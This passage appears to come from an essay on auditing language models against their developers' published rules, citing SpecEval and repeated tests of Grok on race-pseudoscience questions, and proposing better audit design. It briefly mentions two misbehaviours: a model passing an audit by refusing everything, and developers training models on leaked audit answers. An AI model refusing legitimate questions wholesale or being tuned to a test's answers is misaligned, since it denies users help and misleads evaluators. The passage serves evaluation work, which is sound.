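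Audits can show whether these approaches work. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models from six developers with the developers' own published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges, so companies have little reason to object that outsiders imposed their standards. But this kind of audit cannot find violations in cases the rules don't cover, such as the debating essay. *SpecEval* also measures general compliance and does not cover race pseudoscience.

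Scarso and colleagues ran repeated rounds of tests and found changes on Grok's website and refusals that disappeared between model versions. A better audit would put the student's question to every major model after each update, in both plain and academic wording, through both the website and the programming interface. People who know the genetics would have to grade the explanations, since a score out of 100 cannot show whether a model understands the error. The audit should also include questions from historians, teachers and geneticists, or a developer could pass by making its model refuse everything. Some of the questions would have to stay private, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.
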